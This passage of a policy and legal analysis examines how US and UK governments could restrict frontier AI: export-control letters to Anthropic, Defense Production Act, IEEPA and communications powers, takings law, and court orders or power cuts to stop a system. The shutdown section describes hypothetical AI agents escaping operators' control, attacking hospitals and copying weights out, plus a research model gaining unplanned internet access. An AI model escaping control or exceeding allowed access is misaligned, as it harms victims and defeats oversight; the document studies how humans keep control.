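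Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement for new models. Just Security published an analysis arguing that the president could not lawfully create such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. In Anthropic's case, Commerce did claim a statutory basis, and the controls ended before any court could review that claim.

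On the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had planned an open launch but released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but objected to making it the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad release. OpenAI said the government had made a request and did not mention a license requirement like Anthropic's.

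### Is this a licensing system?

Critics from different political camps say that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. On June 26, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the executive order as creating an involuntary system of advance approval, and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warned that a president could use secret rules to reward allies and punish critics. Some commentators suspected retaliation because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

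The critics are right about the effect on these two releases, since Anthropic and OpenAI both needed officials to agree before the general public could use their newest models. Kessler made the threat to other developers fairly clear when, according to S&P Global, he told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer skips the voluntary process.

But a licensing system normally has published conditions, a way to apply, and a license the holder can rely on. Anthropic got its models back through an exemption and a withdrawal, and Lutnick can reverse the withdrawal. OpenAI did not have a formal license either. The arrangement is closer to an informal veto over releases, backed by a power that no court has reviewed. A developer that planned to comply would find this harder to work with than an ordinary license, because it could not know in advance what would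 satisfy the government.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer that refuses the 30-day review should expect a letter like Anthropic's.

The government could restrict models through more regular procedures. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court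 review.

### What stopped

The letter restricted access to two finished models, and its effects were both wider and narrower than the word "shutdown" suggests.

| Activity | Restricted by the June 12 letter? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign persons' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, everywhere | Anthropic ended access |
| Americans' use of the two models | No | Anthropic ended access because it could not sort its users |
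| Access for Anthropic's foreign employees | Yes | Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 on June 26 |
| Use of Anthropic's other models | No | Continued |
| Training of new models | No general ban | No public evidence that it stopped |
| Operation of data centers | No | No public evidence that any halted |

The letter went only to Anthropic, but the interruption also affected customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. On June 30, Anthropic said it would restore access on all three. An order to a developer can therefore take a model off other companies' clouds quickly if the developer cooperates. The interruption came much faster than the 90 days' notice SpaceX must give to take back its machines.

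Anthropic kept the weights of both models and its rights to all its compute. It could use the machines that had served Fable 5 to run other models or train new ones, and it had good reason to do so because it pays for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it. If officials had feared what Anthropic was training, taking Fable 5 offline could even have freed some compute for that training.

A similar letter could slow a training run by keeping foreign employees away from the model. Rozenshtein warns that restricting access to weights might exclude some of the researchers a company needs to fix a safety problem. A developer that depends on foreign staff might have to pause while it reassigned their work, but it could lawfully continue with citizens and permanent residents. An export control gives BIS no obvious way to stop those employees from training a model in the United States and using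 it only inside the company.

BIS would also have to know about the training run. In June, officials acted three days after the release, by which time another company's researchers had been able to try the finished model. A model in training usually has no outside users who could find and report a problem.

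## Emergency powers over private computing

The letter that took Fable 5 offline did not shut down any data centers. Other American laws let the president give orders about factories, equipment and communications in a war or a national emergency. Congress passed these laws with steel mills, radio stations and foreign bank accounts in mind. No president has used one to stop an AI company's machines, though some of the laws are worded broadly enough that a president might try.

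### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national defense. The act's definition of national defense includes energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. Title I lets the government compel companies to act, and Title III lets it pay them to expand production. Title VII lets officials demand information, a power President Biden used on AI developers in 2023.

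| Power | What the president can do | Effect on a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Title I) | Move a defense order ahead of a company's other work | Displaces other users until the company has filled the order |
| Compelled contract (Title I) | Make a company accept a defense order it would rather refuse | Makes the company serve the government |
| Allocation (Title I) | Distribute "materials, services, and facilities" and set conditions on their use | Moves the cluster to another use, and perhaps shuts it |
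| Subsidy (Title III) | Lend money, guarantee loans, make purchases or pay subsidies | Adds capacity |

The Pentagon places about 300,000 priority orders a year, and a company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject one. Oracle already sells cloud services to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon used a priority order to claim most of the Abilene campus's capacity, Oracle would have to serve it before OpenAI, and an OpenAI training run might stop for lack of chips. But the order would have to support an approved defense program, and the Pentagon would have to pay for the computing, so this would be an awkward way to carry out a shutdown.

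Compelled contracts are more controversial. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, writes that some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, think the government can make a company supply products it does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, objects that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. Commerce Department regulations give his view some support, because they let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

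A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk up to a year in prison. The law firm Haynes Boone points out that section 707 of the act protects companies that obey, because nobody is liable for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from compliance. If an order made Oracle displace OpenAI, section 707 should protect Oracle from a lawsuit by OpenAI, but it would not protect Oracle if it acted on its own judgment.

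### How long the act will last

The DPA is in force until December 11, 2026. It was due to expire on September 30, but a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extended it. The clause is part of a stopgap funding law that the president signed on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress will probably pass another stopgap before the deadline. Unless that law extends the DPA again, most of the president's powers under it would expire.

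The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A lapse does not cancel existing government contracts made under the act, but it is less clear that a company would have to keep obeying an allocation order. A few sections, including section 707, never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

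A bill in the House would extend the act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let the president use the priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it still had no Senate companion in August. The new condition would be a modest obstacle for a president worried about an AI model, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

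### Could an allocation order end a training run?

Suppose the president concluded that a model being trained at Abilene threatened American power grids, and the Commerce Department ordered Oracle to stop providing the machines used to train it.

The act's wording favors the government. The president may allocate facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. The act defines facilities as nearly all buildings except farms, churches and homes, along with services related to their use, so the definition easily covers data centers. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation directive can make a company stop producing something, prohibit the use of a facility, or divert the facility to another purpose.

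In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close because it wanted their miners and equipment for copper and other metals needed for the war. The board acted under wartime powers whose wording Congress largely reused in the DPA. On that precedent, officials could plausibly halt a training run to free its chips.

But the board closed the gold mines to move scarce resources to other work, whereas an order meant to leave Oracle's chips idle would not allocate them to anyone. Commerce's regulations permit allocation only when priority orders can't meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the economy, and they require officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An order that singled out one cluster because of the model running on it would be hard to reconcile with those rules, although Commerce could amend them.

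The act's history also helps Oracle and OpenAI. The original DPA had a separate title that let the president requisition property, and Congress let it expire in 1953. A court might conclude that Congress did not intend the allocation power to be used for requisitioning. It would have few modern cases to consult, because presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War. The main recent examples are from the coronavirus pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic use.

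The act also requires the president, before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. An order about one campus might not count as controlling general distribution. A nationwide limit on large training runs probably would, and the president would then have to show that AI chips meet the test.

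The government would have its best case if it needed the machines for another use, and a much weaker one if it admitted that it only wanted the chips switched off. If a model had helped criminals attack power companies, for instance, officials might allocate Abilene for a month to finding and repairing the weaknesses. Judges would be reluctant to dispute that need during an attack.

Even a lawful order might not end the training run, because OpenAI could resume it from a saved copy at other sites. Commerce would have to issue orders to the operators of those sites too, or try to attach a condition that applied to the run wherever it moved. Such a condition would regulate training rather than the use of Abilene, and nothing in the act's history resembles it.

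### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic provide a service. The Pentagon had told Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24 and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly refused two days after the meeting.

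Writing before the deadline, Rozenshtein distinguished two demands the Pentagon might make under the DPA, one of which was that Anthropic supply its existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government could call this the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could reply that it offered no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was certain to win, but that the DPA's broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

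The other possible demand was to use the DPA to make Anthropic retrain Claude without the safeguards built into the model. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, though the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York rejected one such request. The government would have a better legal basis under the DPA, because the FBI relied on a law that only fills gaps in courts' powers. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects, but courts have not settled whether training a model is a form of speech.

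Hegseth never issued a DPA order. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both sell services to the Pentagon and supply much of Anthropic's compute. If they had followed Hegseth's statement literally, they would have had to give up either their military work or their contracts with Anthropic. He could therefore have cut Anthropic off from much of its compute without ordering any data center to do anything.

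The formal designation that Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower. It excluded the company from supplying products or services for national security systems. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, one specific to the military and one that covers federal agencies generally. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with different results.

On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on the military statute and on most of its other claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and exceeded the statute by trying to stop all defense contractors from dealing with the company. The court also used the DPA threat as evidence against the government, because Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger.

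The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court issued an order leaving the second designation in place while the case continued (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On September 25, it upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defense work. The ruling does not stop Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic for other purposes.

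On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

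No court has decided whether the DPA could compel Anthropic to serve the military. In the California case, the parties agreed that Anthropic only provides its models for the Pentagon's systems, and Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon is running it. An order to Anthropic to stop Claude would therefore leave the Pentagon's copies running until the Pentagon turned them off.

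### Using the DPA to build

Title III has been more useful to the Trump administration than Title I. In April 2026, President Trump issued determinations that certain kinds of energy infrastructure were essential to national defense, which made them eligible for DPA money. One covered natural gas production, processing, storage and transmission, and another covered the electricity grid, including transformers and power lines.

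Congress had set aside $1 billion for DPA purchases in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the Energy Department has been spending it:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California
- up to $50 million for power lines that should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia
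- $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announces up to $150 million more for oil refineries. The administration justifies these projects mainly on the grounds of energy security and consumer prices, and has not reserved any of the electricity for AI. But a shortage of power is one of the main limits on new data centers, so more gas and transmission capacity makes them easier to build. The 290 megawatts in Virginia and West Virginia are about a third of the power that the computing equipment at Abilene uses.

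Title III funding does not let the government stop a training run, but the government could attach conditions to the money, such as requiring a data center company that takes a federal loan to report large training runs. The House bill would also let officials require a claim on the borrower's collateral that ranks ahead of private lenders' claims. If the borrower defaulted, the government might have a secured lender's right to disable the chips.

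Purchases and subsidies under the Defense Production Act (DPA) are currently too small to matter much for frontier data centers. Spending more than $50 million on one industrial shortage normally requires an act of Congress, while the Abilene data center's buildings alone required more than $9 billion in loans. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, but it has assigned much of that to chemicals, minerals and munitions.

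### Economic emergencies with a foreign source

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions, including those against the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest, and prohibit the use of that property.

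The president could use IEEPA to shut down some compute very quickly. If a Chinese company owned a cluster in Virginia, the president could freeze it, and any American utility or contractor that continued to serve it would risk prosecution. The act also allows a freeze while officials are still investigating. Presidents have already applied IEEPA to information technology. In June 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on the act to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

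These powers are much harder to use against American developers. The government could point to foreign interests in their property, since the Gulf fund MGX holds shares in Anthropic and is one of the owners of Aligned Data Centers. Courts have generally read "any interest" broadly. But the threat must also have a substantial foreign source. If American engineers were training a dangerous model in Texas, MGX's shares would have little to do with the danger. The president would need another connection, such as evidence that Chinese spies were about to steal the weights, and even then a court might question why the order stopped the training instead of targeting the spies.

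IEEPA also exempts informational materials, such as films and publications. In 2020, federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exemption. It might protect a foreign chatbot's answers or published model weights, but it would be less help to the owner of a cluster, because chips are equipment.

President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it. The decision matters less for a freeze, because IEEPA expressly mentions blocking and prohibiting. It would matter more if a president tried something new, such as charging foreign customers a fee to use American AI chips or requiring every developer with foreign shareholders to get a license to train models.

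### Section 706 and the cables

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest of any American statute to expressly authorizing the government to switch off part of a network. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, he may close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or let a government department use the facility or station. A separate provision covers radio stations and applies in a wider range of emergencies, including public disasters.

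President Franklin Roosevelt used these powers during the Second World War, when the government shut down amateur radio stations and gave a wartime board authority over radio and wire facilities. No president has used section 706 to shut down part of the internet, but in 2010 the sponsors of a Senate cybersecurity bill warned that the section already gave the president almost unchecked power over communications networks. They presented their bill as a narrower alternative.

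The act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, together with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". The fiber lines that connect a data center to outside networks clearly qualify, and so does the equipment that routes traffic through them. It is less clear whether the definition covers a data center used mostly to answer users' questions over the internet. The government could argue that the servers receive and send messages, but their main function is to compute the answers.

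Training fits the definition of wire communication less well. Thousands of chips exchange signals over cables during a run, but a reading literal enough to make the cluster a wire facility would also cover almost any office with networked computers. A court would probably look for clearer evidence that Congress meant to cover such networks. Congress wrote the wire provision in 1942, when wire communication meant the telephone and the telegraph.

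Closing only the outside cables would cut users off from any model served from the site and prevent a thief or an AI agent from copying the weights out over the network. But a training run that used only the chips and data inside the building could continue as long as the staff stayed. The president would need a different power to stop it, such as an emergency order about electricity.

### What Congress has not authorized

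In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared a shortage of weapons for the Korean War. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. A federal judge ruled against the seizure three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed on June 2 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

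Truman had not relied on a statute. The DPA still allowed the president to requisition property, but the government told the court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president had no power of his own to take the mills. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president has the most authority when acting with Congress's approval and the least when acting against its will. Jackson placed the seizure in the weakest category because Congress had considered and rejected, in 1947, a general power to seize factories in labor disputes.

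A president who ordered troops or federal marshals to shut Abilene without a statute would face the same objection. The companies could point out that Congress has since dropped the DPA's requisition power without replacing it with a power over computing. The government could answer that an AI system about to cause mass casualties is more like an invasion than a labor strike, and that presidents may respond to sudden attacks without waiting for Congress. That answer would be more persuasive once an attack had begun than while a model was still in training.

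*Youngstown* also shows that an unlawful order can stay in effect for weeks. Truman held the mills for nearly eight weeks because an appeals court let the government keep them while the Supreme Court considered the case. An order lasting that long would seriously interrupt a developer's work, even if the developer eventually won.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, a seizure statute that the court mentioned in *Youngstown*, is still in force. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces from a plant, mine or other facility, and take possession of the facility if the owner refuses to supply them. The section covers "articles or materials", which fits Nvidia's chips better than Oracle's computing service. Its purpose is to get goods produced, so it would be a poor basis for closing a facility.

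When a president relies on a statute, a court may apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch can claim a power of great economic or political significance. Three of the six justices in the majority in the tariff case relied on the doctrine and rejected an exception for emergency laws. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

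A national cap on training runs, based on a few words in the Defense Production Act (DPA) about allocating facilities, would almost certainly trigger the major questions doctrine, though an order to halt one cluster for a week might not be significant enough. Rozenshtein notes in the government's favor that Congress plainly designed the DPA to direct the economy. But the further an order goes beyond priority access to existing products, the harder it is to defend.

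### Who would have to be paid

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If officials took over Oracle's chips to run defense software, they would owe Oracle roughly the market rent. If that rent matched the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic will pay SpaceX at full capacity, compensation would use up the $1 billion DPA appropriation in about ten days. Section 706 also provides for compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but not when it only closes one.

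The government might owe much less if it only stopped the machines. The owners of the gold mines closed during the war sued over their losses, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* The government had not occupied or used the mines, so the court treated the closure as a regulation of their use. By the same reasoning, Oracle might get nothing if Commerce prohibited a training run for a few weeks. That result would be more doubtful for a longer closure, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, whereas the gold could still be mined later.

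OpenAI might receive no compensation even if Oracle did. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, which left one customer, Omnia, without steel it had a contract to buy. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had ended Omnia's contract without taking it, and so owed Omnia nothing. A developer that rents its compute could likewise lose a year of training time and have no claim against the government, and section 707 of the DPA would probably prevent it from recovering the loss from the operator.

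### Britain's broader power

British ministers have a general emergency power that American presidents lack. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations with almost the same force as an act of Parliament. The regulations can prohibit activities and requisition, confiscate or destroy property, "with or without compensation". Ministers could use them to close a data center without having to argue that it was a wire facility or that they were allocating its chips.

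Ministers can make emergency regulations only if an emergency has started or is about to start, and existing laws are inadequate or too slow. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or involve war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. A model that was already disabling hospitals would probably meet this test, but one that might become dangerous after another six months of training would not. The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

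Governments have been reluctant to use Part 2. They did not use it even during the coronavirus pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate act and ministers relied heavily on public health law.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, contains a narrower power that ministers could use sooner. As introduced, the bill would extend cybersecurity regulation to data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Ministers could direct a regulated company to take specific steps when a threat to its systems endangered national security. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

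The bill is meant for threats such as hackers and compromised equipment. A minister could plausibly use it to make an operator isolate machines that an AI agent was using to attack other networks. It would be harder to use against a training run that had not breached anyone's security. The powers would also cover only regulated companies' services in Britain, so a developer could continue the same run in Texas.

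## Stopping a system: court orders, power cuts and the proposed kill-switch law

President Trump said in September 2026 that the country would "always have something to stop" dangerous AI systems, according to Scribner's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But seven weeks later, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that if an AI system escaped its operators' control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its electricity quickly.

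The report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab covers American authority over the facilities where finished models run. Serving a model takes much less compute than training it, so these sites are smaller and more numerous than training sites. The report assumes a moderately dangerous system running on machines that officials can identify. In a much larger catastrophe, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

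### From monitoring to the power cut

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | Developer, or the company that deploys the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | Voluntary, and the companies' records may be incomplete |
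| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Other companies may run copies |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges, building operators | Many separate companies, and laws that are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or machines outside the United States |

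The early steps can be very fast if the developer cooperates. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. But OpenAI decides when to use its halt system, so an outsider would have to persuade the company to use it or find a legal way to compel it.

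To show how the early steps can fail, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

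If the firm can't or won't stop the agent, the data center operator could switch off the machines, but it may have promised not to interrupt its customer's service. A court order would resolve that conflict, which is why Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic way to get a shutdown when companies don't act voluntarily.

### Asking a judge to stop the machines

A hospital that the agent attacked could sue the firm in federal court. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets a victim with a large enough loss seek an injunction as well as damages. But the law applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, so the firm would argue that it never meant its agent to attack hospitals. That defense would be much weaker if the firm left the agent running after the hospital warned it. The hospital could also bring claims such as negligence, which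 don't require intent.

A state attorney general could also sue on behalf of the state's residents, and the Justice Department can ask for an injunction against an ongoing fraud.

The fastest civil remedy is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours. A preliminary injunction usually lasts until the end of the case, but the defendant gets to argue against it first. Federal courts generally apply the same test to both. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which the civil rights organization filed in a lawsuit over xAI's power supply, sets out the four things a plaintiff must show:

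- it will probably win the case
- it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favors it
- the order is in the public interest

The hospital would have little trouble showing irreparable harm, since money can't make up for a patient's death. The main dispute would be over whether it was likely to win its case, because courts have hardly considered who is responsible for an AI agent that acts against its owner's wishes.

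A judge can issue a restraining order without hearing from the defendant, but only if sworn statements show that harm would occur before the defendant could respond. The order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the defendant agrees.

The order binds the defendants, their employees and agents, and anyone else who knows about it and actively helps them disobey. An operator that kept the machines running might belong to the last group, though it could argue that it was only performing its contract. The hospital would do better to name the operator as a defendant and ask the judge to order the operator to switch off specific machines. Such an order would also satisfy contracts like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, which allow suspension only when an order expressly requires it.

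The plaintiff normally has to provide security, often a bond, to compensate the defendants if the order turns out to be wrong. The amount might be modest for a few racks, but for a whole frontier site it could be far more than a hospital can afford, because two weeks of the compute Anthropic rents from SpaceX will cost more than $1.4 billion at the full rate. Judges can lower the amount or waive it, as the NAACP asked the court to do in its case. The federal government doesn't have to provide security.

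### How fast a court can act

Microsoft has used this procedure against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. On February 22, 2010, a federal judge in Virginia granted the company a restraining order that cut off 277 internet domains used by the Waledac botnet. In March 2011, about five weeks after Microsoft sued, the company and US marshals seized the Rustock botnet's servers from five hosting companies. A private company can therefore get a court order to remove machines from commercial data centers. But Microsoft had investigated both botnets for months before suing, whereas a victim of a new AI system would have to gather evidence during the attack.

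Prosecutors may be able to act faster with a search warrant, which a magistrate judge can approve by telephone. Federal rules let officers seize property used to commit a crime. The warrant requires probable cause, which is a lower standard than showing a likely win at trial. Officers could not carry away a hall full of AI servers, but they could take control of the hall or remove the few machines that ran the AI agent. The government would still have to identify a crime, and criminal law is poorly suited to a system that acts without any human's intent.

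Both routes are much less effective against a training run. A plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused, and people who fear what a model might do next year would probably fail that test. A judge would also want evidence about the run, which the developer has and the plaintiff does not.

### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

A pending case in Mississippi shows how an ordinary environmental suit can threaten a frontier data center's power supply. In July 2025, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, to run gas turbines for the Colossus II data center, about a mile away in Tennessee. Within four days of hearing the plans, the state's environmental regulator decided that the turbines needed no permit because they would stay on trailers and leave within a year. By December there were 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least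 495 megawatts. By June 2026 there were 57, according to court filings described in the Mississippi Free Press.

The NAACP argues that the turbines are a power plant and need permits and pollution controls under the Clean Air Act. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs emphasize that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long. The act lets private groups sue polluters, but they must first give 60 days' notice. The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued on April 14. On May 6 it asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported.

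xAI and MZX have explained what such an order would do. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) summarizes a brief in which they told an appeals court that "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function". The brief also says that the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An injunction about air pollution in Mississippi could therefore interrupt several companies' models in Tennessee, none of which has anything to do with the complaint.

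The companies have an interest in making the consequences sound severe. They also argue in their brief that the problem is temporary. They say a state order sets a retirement date for each turbine, nearly a dozen are already gone, and the site is moving to permanent power with permits. xAI also disputes that the turbines have caused any violation of air quality standards.

### The Justice Department takes xAI's side

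The federal government has opposed the suit almost from the start. It told the court in a notice quoted by Utility Dive that American policy is to "sustain and enhance America’s global AI dominance", and supported xAI's request for more time to answer the injunction motion. In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, also backed the company. Stanley told the court that the military relied on a government version of Grok and had used it in recent attacks on Iran.

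The department argues that enforcing federal law is the president's job under the Constitution, so a private group can't continue a suit over the government's objection. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but held that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to end the suit on its own. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) notes that the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, had refused to pause the case. Four days after Brown's ruling, the department filed a new claim asking her to declare that the government has the power to end the suit, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

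On October 30, Judge Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved rules. She thus rejected one of xAI's main defenses but has not decided whether the company broke the law. In late November, the case page of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, listed no later ruling, and the request to stop the turbines had been pending for more than six months.

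That delay is unusually long for a request of this kind, and much of it came from the government's attempts to end the case. A victim who asked a court to stop an AI system could face the same resistance if the military used the system or the machines it ran on. Even if the victim had a good claim, the court would consider the Pentagon's needs under the public interest part of the test.

The department's constitutional argument could also limit future AI laws. If Congress let citizens sue over unsafe training runs, and the courts accepted the argument, a president who favored a developer could have the suits dismissed. A hospital's suit over its own injuries would be less vulnerable, because the hospital would not be enforcing federal law on behalf of the public. Judge Brown rejected the argument partly because she thought the NAACP's members were also seeking a remedy for harm to themselves.

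The Clean Air Act does let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act much faster when pollution poses an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health. The agency can order a source to stop for up to 60 days without going to court first. In May 2021 it used this power to halt an oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands after droplets of oil fell on nearby homes. The EPA could conceivably do the same to a data center's turbines, but only because of their emissions. No federal agency has a similar power for dangers from AI.

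### Texas Senate Bill 6

Utilities can't disconnect a customer just because they are worried about it. They generally have to serve anyone in their territory who pays and meets their technical terms, and state regulators approve the grounds for disconnection, which typically include nonpayment and electrical hazards. A utility that cut off the Abilene data center because of a model running there would probably break these rules.

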